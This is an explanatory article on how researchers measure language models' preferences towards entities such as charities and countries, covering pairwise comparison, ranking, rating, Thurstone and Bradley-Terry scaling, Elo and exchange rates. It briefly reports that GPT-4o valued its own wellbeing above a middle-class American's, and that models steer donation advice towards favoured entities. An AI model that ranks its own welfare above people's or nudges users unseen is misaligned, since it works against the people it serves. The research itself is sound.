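# Pairwise comparison, ranking and rating as ways to measure language models' attitudes to entities

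## What does it mean to measure a language model's attitude to an entity?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The training text mentions many countries, companies, charities, politicians and products, and the trained model responds more favorably to some of them than to others. For example, if a user asks which of two charities deserves a donation and gives only their names, the model may pick the same one nine times out of ten. Researchers measure such leanings with methods taken mostly from surveys, psychology and economics.

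An *entity* here is a named thing that can be compared with others of its kind. A model's *prior* towards an entity is the attitude it shows when the prompt (the text that the model receives) contains no information about the entity except its name. If the prompt also includes a charity's annual report, the model's answer about that charity reflects some mixture of the prior and the report. Priors also appear in tasks that aren't about taste. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers classification tasks about politicians, countries and companies. The models systematically classed conflict regions as low in "humanitarian resilience", which suggests that they rely heavily on learned associations with instability.

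*Preference* here means only a regular pattern in a model's answers, though the word sounds like a claim about an inner life. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a disposition to choose one thing over another, to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) claims only that a model behaves *as if* it had an ordering of the options, whatever the mechanism.

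The patterns matter because people ask models for advice about these entities. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used prompts in which a user has just won $1,000 in a lottery and asks which of two entities should get it. The models' advice tended to follow preferences that the researchers had measured separately. A real user sees only one answer and has no way of telling that the model would have named the same charity to almost everyone.

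### Four charities, three formats

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's priors towards four charities, A, B, C and D. There are three main ways to ask.

| Format | Number of questions | Example | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 6 | "Which does more good, A or B?" | Six winners |
| Direct ranking | 1 | "Rank A, B, C and D from most good to least." | One order |
| Rating | 4 | "How much good does A do, from 1 to 10?" | Four numbers |

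The six pairwise questions are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. With *n* entities there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of questions grows quickly. Slama and colleagues had 72 entities, which make 2,556 pairs, and asked about each pair five times. Rating the same 72 entities would take 72 questions per round. This difference is a large part of why researchers care whether the formats that need fewer questions give the same result.

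Pairwise questions are usually *forced choices*, which allow no tie, no abstention and no "it depends". *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". This produces an answer every time, but a single reply doesn't show whether the model has a strong preference, a weak one or none. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) let GPT-4o answer "no preference" in comparisons of human lives by country, the model did so every time.

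The three kinds of data also differ in what they can represent. Comparing four charities in pairs gives six results, which can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of these match an ordering of the charities. The other 40 contain at least one *circular preference*, where the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. A direct ranking can't contain a circular preference because the model has to list the names in order, so a ranking is no evidence that the model's pairwise choices would be consistent. Ratings can't be circular either, but they can contain ties, and they give some information about distance. If A gets 9, B and C get 8, and D gets 3, then D is far behind the others, provided that the model uses the scale evenly.

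To compare formats, a researcher first turns each kind of data into an order. Ratings and rankings need little conversion. For pairwise choices, the researcher usually fits a statistical model that assigns each entity a number, called a *latent score* (or *utility*), so that the scores together explain the choices. The researcher then calculates a *rank correlation*, which measures how closely two orders agree. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical.

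Suppose the pairwise questions yield the order A, B, C, D and the ranking question yields A, B, D, C. The two orders agree on five pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho uses how far each charity moved. C and D each moved one place, so the squared moves add up to 2, and rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. Because the two measures give different values for the same swap, a rho from one study and a tau from another are not directly comparable.

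### Why a preference is a probability

If a researcher asks a model the AB question twice, the two answers may differ. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lower values of a setting called *temperature* concentrate the draw on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the most likely one.

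At a temperature of zero, a model that leans towards A by 51 to 49 will answer "A" every time, just like one that leans by 99 to 1, so the researcher can't tell how strong the preference is. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) raises a related concern, that the most probable answer may not be typical of what users get, since most systems sample in practice. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), several leading models also no longer let users set the temperature. That study ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 six times each at one fixed temperature, with 30 simulated survey respondents per run, and its summary score still varied from run to run by 0.12 and 0.08 respectively.

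A model's answer can also vary with the wording of the question and the order of the options. "Which charity does more good?" and "Which charity has the better effect on the world?" may draw different answers, and so may "A or B?" and "B or A?". Repeatedly sampling one prompt doesn't remove this effect, because the prompt biases every sample in the same direction, so the researcher also has to vary the prompt. Chawla and colleagues presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each of the eight combinations repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues likewise presented each pair in both orders, then pooled the counts and recorded the result as the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*.

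So the finding for a pair is a frequency, such as "the model chooses A 60% of the time". A more lopsided preference takes fewer questions to establish. If the model chooses A 90% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will favour the wrong charity less than 1% of the time. At 60%, the majority will be wrong about 32% of the time. Entities the model favours almost equally will therefore swap ranks between runs even if nothing is wrong with the method.

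Calling the six answers independent assumes that the researcher asks each question in a *fresh session*, a context that holds no earlier questions or answers. If all six questions go into one conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next, and may stay in line with them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* even treats each session as comparable to a separate respondent in a survey.

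*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that models have a stable prior despite all this variation. The researchers asked models to spread probabilities over 300 American airports as destinations for a described traveller, up to 20 times per prompt, with no shared history between answers. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave 19 destinations from Indianapolis in a single answer and 32 over twenty answers. Repeated answers kept adding unlikely destinations, but the few most probable ones settled quickly. Llama models of different sizes also differed from one another more than any one model did when the researchers changed the traveller, the context or the season. These results would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise, although what the researchers call an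 "implicit world prior" is broader than a prior towards an entity, because their prompts supplied a scenario as well as names.

### Liking, judging and predicting

Suppose charity A buys mosquito nets and charity B trains guide dogs. A researcher could ask a model which it likes more, which does more good, or which most people would rather give to. Someone could reasonably answer "B", "A" and "B". These answers are consistent because the first question is about liking, the second calls for a judgement, and the third calls for a prediction about other people.

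Studies that report "preferences" do not all measure the same kind of attitude. Slama and colleagues ask for a judgement. Their pairwise prompt tells the model to select the entity with "the most positive impact on the world", and their ranking prompt tells it to order entities from the best for the world to the one that does the least good. The *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), which publishes current models' rankings of people, companies and countries, is mostly meant to measure liking. One of its questions about pairs of people is "Who do you care about more?", and its publisher, the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, presents the results as each model's own preferences and not as facts about the entities.

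It isn't always clear whether a question measures what a model likes or what it predicts. The dashboard also includes a question about which of two companies the model trusts more to be a force for good, and a model could answer based on how much it likes the companies or on what it expects them to do. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life it would prefer for itself. This appears to be a question about liking, but they used the model's choices to predict those of a broadly representative sample of Americans.

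A fair comparison of formats uses the same question in each one. If the pairwise prompt asks which charity the model likes and the rating prompt asks how much good each one does, a low rank correlation may have nothing to do with the formats. Even when the question is the same, researchers can't be sure that a model distinguishes the three senses. It may answer "which do you like?" by working out which charity does more good, and the reply "A" wouldn't show whether it had done so.

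### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have long distinguished what people say they want from what they choose. For language models, a *stated preference* is the model's answer to a question about what it favours, and a *revealed preference* is what its choices in a concrete task imply. Researchers agree on this distinction but disagree about what counts as a concrete task.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles that models endorse in the abstract with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and treats the decisions as revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The model first says which value is more important in every pairing of 16 values. It then picks actions in about 3,000 dilemmas, and each value that supports the chosen action scores a win. Wang and colleagues object that these choices are still hypothetical, since a model that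 says it would divert a runaway trolley doesn't actually divert one. In their own experiments, the model names the task it wants on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. For example, if it chooses the longer of two lists to alphabetise, it has to alphabetise that list.

By that stricter standard, all three formats in the charity example measure stated preferences. Donation advice is harder to classify because the experiment involves no actual donations, but a real user would receive the same advice. That may be concrete enough for someone worried about the effect on users.

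### What a perfectly consistent respondent would do

Pairwise comparison, ranking and rating all give the same order, apart from ties, when a respondent has a fixed score for each charity and answers using only those scores. For example, the scores might be 9 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D. In pairwise questions, the respondent always picks the charity with the higher score, so A wins three times, B twice, C once and D never. When asked for a ranking, the respondent gives A, B, C, D. When asked for ratings, the respondent reports the scores. A coarse scale might force a tie (on a scale of 1 to 3, A and B could both get a 3), but it can't put B above A.

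Such scores exist under fairly mild conditions, and Mazeika and colleagues state the standard ones for a finite set of options. Preferences must be *complete*, meaning that for any two options the respondent prefers one or is indifferent, and *transitive*, meaning that a respondent who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If both conditions hold, we can assign each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher one. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing.

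For the formats to agree, the scores must also stay the same when the question format changes. If showing C and D alongside A and B changes how A compares with B, or if a name scores higher because it is listed first, each format can produce a consistent order that differs from the others. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who either chooses between fruits two at a time or ranks them all at once. If Alice were fully rational, her answers would in a sense match. Leibo and colleagues think a match is very unlikely in practice, for both humans and language models, because of order and framing effects.

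People's ratings can also change with the wording of the question. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), participants scored material under pairs of prompts that differed only in surface wording, such as "like this answer" and "prefer this response". Average scores moved by 17.7 points across the two pairs tested, but only one shift was statistically significant.

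A model's answers can be inconsistent even on questions of fact. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares the figures that models give for entities, such as the populations of cities, with their choices when asked which of two entities has the higher figure. The choices often contradicted the models' own figures. The study tests several shortcuts that might explain this, including favouring the more famous entity and favouring whichever entity is in a particular position in the question. A model can evidently have a usable score for each entity but not use it when asked to compare two.

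## How do pairwise choices become a scale?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model each of the six charity questions ten times. The result is a table of counts showing, for example, that the model chose A over B eight times and B over A twice. The simplest scale is the total number of times the model chose each charity, called the *win count* or *Borda count*. It gives a sensible order when every pair is compared equally often.

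Win counts ignore how popular each rival is, so a charity that wins five of ten questions against popular rivals gets the same count as one that wins five of ten against unpopular ones. They also give no probability for any particular pair, so researchers can't check them against new answers. To fix these problems, a researcher has to assume something about how an entity's score produces choices. Research on language models mostly relies on two such assumptions, one from 1927 and one from 1952.

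### Thurstone's model

People who compare the same two handwriting samples several times don't always prefer the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that each look at a sample produces a slightly different impression of its quality. The impressions of one sample follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value, and the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

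In modern notation, each entity *x* has a mean score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the impressions of it fluctuate. If the fluctuations of A and B are independent, the difference between the two impressions is also normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ²(A) + σ²(B). A wins whenever this difference is positive, so

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

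where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Equal means give Φ(0), or 50%.

Thurstone's full law also has a term for correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual, while an unusually fine sample may make the other look worse. Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes zero correlation and equal variances, so only the means differ. If the common standard deviation is the unit of measurement, then μ(A) − μ(B) = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the proportion of judgements that favour A. Thurstone recommended this case only for "rather coarse scaling".

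The law applies most directly to a single observer who judges every pair many times, which is closer to repeated sampling from one language model than to an opinion poll. Thurstone was more cautious about applying it to groups of people, because prejudices might divide them. He still tried the method on attitudes to nationalities soon afterwards, and *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* introduces this as a "rather severe test" of the law. Studies that have language models compare countries today use much the same design.

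### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other standard model in 1952. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Each entity has a positive strength π, and

P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

An entity of strength 3 therefore beats an entity of strength 1 three times out of four. The latent score is the logarithm of the strength, λ = ln π, which is usually more convenient to work with. The *odds* that A beats B are A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the logarithm of the odds is λ(A) − λ(B).

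Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen derivations of this formula. One starts from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain, so if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Another uses the psychologist Duncan Luce's *choice axiom*, a strong assumption that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on the other options available. If A, B and C have strengths 3, 1 and 4, someone choosing among all three picks A 3/8 of the time and B 1/8 of the time, the same 3-to-1 ratio as when only A and B are available.

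The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the fluctuations are normally distributed, which gives Thurstone's formula. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, the fluctuations usually follow a lopsided curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither derivation was meant to describe a neural network, and in practice the two fitted models are usually very similar, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

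An example shows how similar the two scaling models are. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. Both scaling models turn each 84% into a distance, add the two distances, and turn the total back into the probability that the language model chooses A over C.

| Step | Bradley-Terry | Equal-variance Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A to B | ln(0.84/0.16) = ln 5.25 = 1.658 | Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 0.994 |
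| Distance from A to C | 2 × 1.658 = 3.316 | 2 × 0.994 = 1.989 |
| P(A over C) | 1/(1 + e^−3.316) = 96.5% | Φ(1.989) = 97.7% |

(The small discrepancy in the doubled Thurstone distance is rounding. Its unit here is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. In Thurstone's own unit both distances would be 1.414 times as large, and the probability would be the same.)

Multiplying odds gives the same Bradley-Terry answer. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 5.25 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 5.25 × 5.25 = 27.6 to 1, and 27.6/28.6 is 96.5%. A researcher would need a lot of data to distinguish this prediction from Thurstone's. If the language model chooses between A and C ten times, the probability that A wins all ten is 70% under Bradley-Terry and 79% under Thurstone.

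### Fitting the scores

Real choices rarely fit a scale this exactly. Four charities form six pairs, each with an observed frequency, but their scores have only three independent distances between them, so in general no set of scores reproduces all six frequencies. Researchers usually use *maximum likelihood*, choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. For each pair, they multiply the number of times A won by ln P(A over B) and the number of times B won by ln P(B over A), then add up the results over all pairs. A computer adjusts the scores until this total stops rising.

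In a Bradley-Terry fit, each entity's expected number of wins, calculated from the fitted scores, equals the number it actually won. Hamilton and colleagues show that once the number of comparisons for each pair is known, the fit depends only on each entity's total wins. Here are two sets of invented results for three charities, with ten questions per pair.

| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Total wins (A, B, C) |
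|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8–2 | 7–3 | 8–2 | 15, 10, 5 |
| Second set | 7–3 | 8–2 | 7–3 | 15, 10, 5 |
| Bradley-Terry fit to either | 6.8–3.2 | 8.2–1.8 | 6.8–3.2 | 15, 10, 5 |

Both sets give A a score of 0.76, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.76. These scores fit the second set almost perfectly but not the first, where A beats C less often than it beats B, even though C has a lower score than B. Under Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstone, this pattern can arise only from sampling noise, but Chawla and colleagues found it more often than noise could explain in the repeated choices of seven language models.

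When every pair has the same number of answers, the Bradley-Terry model ranks entities in the same order as their win counts. The model also estimates the distances between entities, which yield predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

A bad fit can't be detected from the scores alone, so researchers usually hold back some of the choices and test whether the scores predict them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, splits the pairs into five parts and predicts each part from a Bradley-Terry fit to the other four. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a Thurstone fit only if it predicts at least 85% of held-out pairs correctly, and all 28 of its fits passed. Makur and Singh's *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a formal test of whether a set of comparisons could have come from a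 given model in this family.

### A scale without a zero

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction, because the formulas use only the differences between scores. Software therefore sets the zero point by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one entity a score of zero.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates the second convention with 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. In a Thurstone model with Stockholm set to zero, London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561. The predicted chance that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.982 − 0.561), or 66%. (Cattelan's unit includes the square root of 2.) In the data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, which also comes to 66% if each university gets half of the undecided. Stockholm was the least popular of the six,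 but its score of zero doesn't show whether students liked it. Cattelan points out that two people can make the same choice in every pair even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, a language model might rank a charity last in a list of 72 and still rate it eight out of ten.

Distances on the scale also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how consistently the model chooses. Suppose the answer to a fixed prompt is a single token, "A" or "B". Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between the two tokens, so an 84% preference becomes a 96.5% preference and every Bradley-Terry distance doubles, although only a sampling setting has changed. Mazeika and colleagues checked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and found that the fitted means correlated above 0.99. This suggests that relative positions are stable, but a correlation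 stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a common factor. If the charities are twice as far apart for one language model as for another, the first may simply answer more consistently.

### Elo ratings and win counts

Some studies report Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning, so an 84% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 288 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the constant *K* controls how far one game can move a rating. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one.

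Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, used Elo to rank language models by the votes of people who compared anonymous answers. By December of that year, the site's operators had replaced the running Elo calculation with a fitted Bradley-Terry model because it gave "significantly more stable ratings", according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update (2023). A running Elo rating depends on the order of the games and gives recent ones more weight. That suits chess players, who improve with practice, but not entities such as charities, which don't change during an experiment.

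Slama and colleagues avoided this problem with what they call *batch Elo*. Every entity starts at 1500, all comparisons count at once, and each entity receives a single update:

rating = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins).

Because all the starting ratings are equal, the expected result of every comparison is one half. With 72 entities, each has 71 opponents and 35.5 expected wins in one round of questions. An entity that wins every time ends on 1500 + 32 × 35.5 = 2636, and one that loses every time ends on 364. Each additional win adds exactly 32 points, regardless of the opponent. If all pairs have valid answers, batch Elo is therefore a linear function of the win count. It is not a fitted Bradley-Terry model, although such a model can go by the same name.

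The choice of method hardly affects the order of the entities. With complete data, batch Elo, win counts and Bradley-Terry all give the same order, and most of Slama and colleagues' results are Spearman correlations, which use only the order. But the methods differ in what the distances between scores mean. Under ordinary Elo, a lead of 288 points means an 84% chance of winning. Under batch Elo, it means nine more wins out of 71, and if the researchers doubled the number of entities, a similar pattern of choices would produce leads about twice as large. Using batch Elo scores in a regression, as Slama and colleagues did to predict refusals, means assuming that equal differences in win counts are equal differences in preference.

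Missing answers also affect the two methods differently. Slama and colleagues left invalid answers out of the calculation, so the expected wins are half of the valid comparisons, and the formula reduces to 1500 + 16 × (wins − losses). An entity that wins 60 comparisons and loses 11 gets 2284. An entity that wins 30 and loses 5 gets only 1900, despite winning a slightly larger share, because missing comparisons pull a rating towards 1500. Over 98% of trials in their preference questions were valid, so this distortion should be small, but it could be serious in a study with many refusals.

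### The cost of asking about every pair

Slama and colleagues compared 72 entities, which form 2,556 pairs. They asked each language model five questions about each pair, for a total of 12,780 queries per model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares 144 scenarios, twice the number of entities, which form 10,296 pairs. At ten questions per pair, the study needed 102,960 queries, about eight times as many.

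A set of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, and asking ten questions about each pair would take about 1.25 million queries. Researchers building scales this large ask about only some of the pairs and use the fitted model to estimate the rest. For example, *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) placed 500 items on a scale using 12,500 comparisons.

### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

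Nutter and colleagues took their procedure from Mazeika and colleagues, as have several other recent studies. The original items are 500 "outcomes", which are short descriptions of events and not entities in the sense used here. They range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The researchers put the outcomes to the language model two at a time as forced choices, in both orders, and for most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They chose the pairs adaptively:

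1. They draw a random set of starting pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, put these to the language model, and fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. They ask about a random batch of these pairs. If too few qualify, they loosen the cutoffs, and if that isn't enough they add pairs at random.
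4. They fit the model again with the new answers and return to step 2.

If one outcome is already far above another, the answer is predictable and the researcher learns little from comparing them. With the same number of queries, Mazeika and colleagues got more accurate scales from closely matched pairs than from random ones. But this makes raw win counts nearly useless. Because outcomes are increasingly compared with others of similar standing, a very popular outcome and a very unpopular one could both win about half of their later comparisons. Only a fitted model that accounts for what each outcome was compared with can separate them.

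Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance as well as its own mean, whereas Nutter and colleagues used the equal-variance version. Separate variances make the model much more flexible, but they double the number of parameters to estimate, and a higher position on the scale no longer always means a higher chance of winning. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. A is highest on the scale but beats C less often than B does, which the equal-variance model couldn't reproduce.

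The researchers tested the fitted scores on held-out choices. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean score. They ran 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. The largest models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so the trend covers only that generation and earlier ones.

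The researchers also looked for the scale inside the models by training *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an outcome's mean and variance from a model's internal activity as it reads that outcome. In the larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the directly fitted scores did. Since each prediction is based on one outcome alone, this suggests that these models encode something like a score for each outcome before comparing it with another.

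The accuracy figures support the claim that one set of scores predicts most of a large model's choices between these outcomes. This is narrower than Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Accuracy may rise with size partly because larger models gave more lopsided answers, and the winner of a 95–5 pair is easier to predict than the winner of a 55–45 pair. The test also counts each prediction only as right or wrong, so a model can pass it with scores that order the outcomes correctly but imply badly wrong probabilities.

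Nutter and colleagues measure decisiveness separately, as the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, expressed as a percentage, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. A language model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always makes the same choice for each pair scores 100. Qwen3-14B scored 65.3 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8. After the researchers trained both models on invented documents describing particular behaviours, Qwen's score fell to 33.4 and Llama's to 41.6. The measured strength of a preference evidently depends on a model's training history as well as its size, and even training on unrelated material can weaken it.

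### Exchange rates

A ranking might show that a language model prefers saving a life in Japan to saving a life in the United States. It can't show how many American lives the model would choose over one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated such *exchange rates* by making quantities part of the options. Each outcome has the form "*N* units of *X*", and the researchers put many quantities of many goods on one Thurstone scale. For each good they then fit a curve,

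U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *U* is the score of *N* units, *a* is how strongly the score responds to quantity, and *b* is the score of a single unit. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. When the curve fits a good poorly, they drop that good from the analysis.

Two quantities are worth the same when their scores are equal. Suppose two goods have the same *a*, and one unit of the first scores *d* higher than one unit of the second. Then one unit of the first is worth e^(*d*/*a*) units of the second. If *a* is 1 and *d* is 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o, whose fitted scores are equal for one Japanese life and about ten American lives. Using the same method, they found that GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

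The rate depends on *d* divided by *a*, so it can be large either because the model strongly favours one good or because its choices depend little on the quantities. With an *a* of 1 and equal variances of 1, a 10-to-1 rate implies that the model picks the favoured country in about 95% of one-life-against-one-life comparisons. With an *a* of 0.25, the same rate implies that it picks that country only about 66% of the time. Forced choice is another reason for doubt, since GPT-4o always chose the "no preference" option when Khan and colleagues offered one in comparisons of this kind.

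Exchange rates also require a model's choices to change sensibly with quantity, both within one good and across different goods. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests this with "ladders" of seven graded statements. A language model might order the statements in one ladder correctly 90% of the time and still choose incoherently when comparing them with statements from outside the ladder. Exchange rates depend on these outside comparisons, which are harder than recognising that a hundred lives are better than ten. The study therefore compares every statement in a ladder with 30 outside statements, 20 times each, and examines how the win rate changes from one step of the ladder to the next.

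### Where fitting breaks down

Suppose a fifth charity, E, beats every other charity in all ten questions. In a Bradley-Terry model, if E's score is 3 higher than A's, E has a 62% chance of winning all ten questions against A. A lead of 5 raises this to 94%, and a lead of 7 to 99%. A larger lead always fits the data better, so the best score for E is infinite. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler describes the same failure in terms of probabilities, which the fit can push to 0 or 1.

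In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding this. For every way of dividing the entities into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition in terms of a network with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Finite and unique scores exist exactly when the arrows lead from every entity to every other, directly or through other entities. The example fails this condition because no arrow leads to E.

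The perfectly consistent respondent with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 gives answers that fail Ford's condition. The charity with the higher score always wins, so no finite Bradley-Terry scores exist. A respondent with scores of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2 would give exactly the same answers. The distances on a pairwise scale come entirely from inconsistent choices, as Thurstone understood when he built his scales from comparisons that people sometimes get wrong.

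Language models can be very consistent in their choices. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* sets a pass mark of 95% for repeating the same answer to the same film question at a temperature of zero. If a model's answer to each pair never changes, asking again adds no information, and the scores can be finite only if the choices form a circular chain through all the films. The distances between scores then measure how much the model contradicts itself across pairs rather than how strongly it prefers one film to another.

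The standard remedy is a *penalty term*, which subtracts from the likelihood when scores are far from zero. Cattelan describes versions of this for tournaments in which one player wins every match. The score becomes finite, but its size depends on the penalty. For example, if an entity wins all ten comparisons against a reference entity held at zero, its best score is about 1.6 when the penalty is half the square of the score, and about 3.4 when the penalty is a tenth as strong. Batch Elo always gives finite ratings, but only because its scale stops at the maximum number of wins.

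Even when finite scores exist, the distances between them are uncertain if the language model almost always gives the same answer. If a model picks A in ten answers out of ten, its true probability of picking A could be 99.9%, but it could also be 74%, which would produce ten out of ten about one time in twenty. These probabilities correspond to distances of 6.9 and 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Thurstone warned in 1927 that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable and should not carry equal weight. With 100 answers per pair, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at 55% and about 1.0 at 99%. The top and bottom of a scale, where an entity wins or loses almost every comparison, are therefore usually the least certain parts, although they get the most attention. Occasional random answers add to the uncertainty, and Chawla and colleagues include a term for such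 answers in their Bradley-Terry model.

The comparisons also have to connect all the entities. If a researcher compares countries only with countries and charities only with charities, each group gets a separate scale with its own arbitrary zero. A country at 1.5 and a charity at 0.5 could be in either order, because adding 10 to every charity's score would fit the data equally well. Cattelan makes the same point about two studies of beverages, which researchers can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that connection alone isn't enough, because one group might win every comparison with the other. And if a single pair, such as France and Oxfam, is the only link, any error in the measured distance between them shifts every country relative to every charity.

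## How do direct rankings and ratings work?

In direct ranking, a language model puts a list of entities in order, and in direct rating, it gives each entity a numerical score. Both methods avoid most of the work of pairwise comparison, which needs thousands of questions and a statistical model to produce an order. But they rely on the language model to keep track of the whole list or to use the scale sensibly.

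### Ranking a whole list

In their direct ranking prompt, Slama and colleagues told the models to include every entity on the list and no others, and to put the answer in XML tags, text labels that help a program find the names. They also acknowledged that preferences are subjective and asked for a reasonable ranking anyway. They used similar wording in their donation questions to reduce refusals.

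One ranking isn't enough, because sampling adds noise and the order in which the prompt lists the names may affect the answer. Slama and colleagues asked for the ranking five times, shuffled the list each time, and took each entity's median rank. If a charity comes 3rd, 4th, 3rd, 31st and 4th, its median rank is 4 and its mean rank is 9. The median is less sensitive to the one outlying rank, which might be a mistake in reading the model's output. But the median of five ranks is always a whole number, so two entities can easily tie.

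Median ranks also give no probabilities and only a rough idea of distance. For these, researchers can fit the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to lists. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe it as a series of choices. The respondent picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from the remaining names, and so on to the end. At each step, an entity's chance of being picked is its strength π divided by the total strength of the names still available. For a ranking that runs from x₁ down to xₙ,

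P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = the product, over each position j, of π(xⱼ) / (π(xⱼ) + π(xⱼ₊₁) + … + π(xₙ)).

Suppose charities A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2. The model puts A first with probability 5/10. If it does, B and C remain, and B comes second with probability 3/5. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 30%.

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5/10 × 3/5 | 30.0% |
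| A, C, B | 5/10 × 2/5 | 20.0% |
| B, A, C | 3/10 × 5/7 | 21.4% |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 2/7 | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 2/10 × 5/8 | 12.5% |
| C, B, A | 2/10 × 3/8 | 7.5% |

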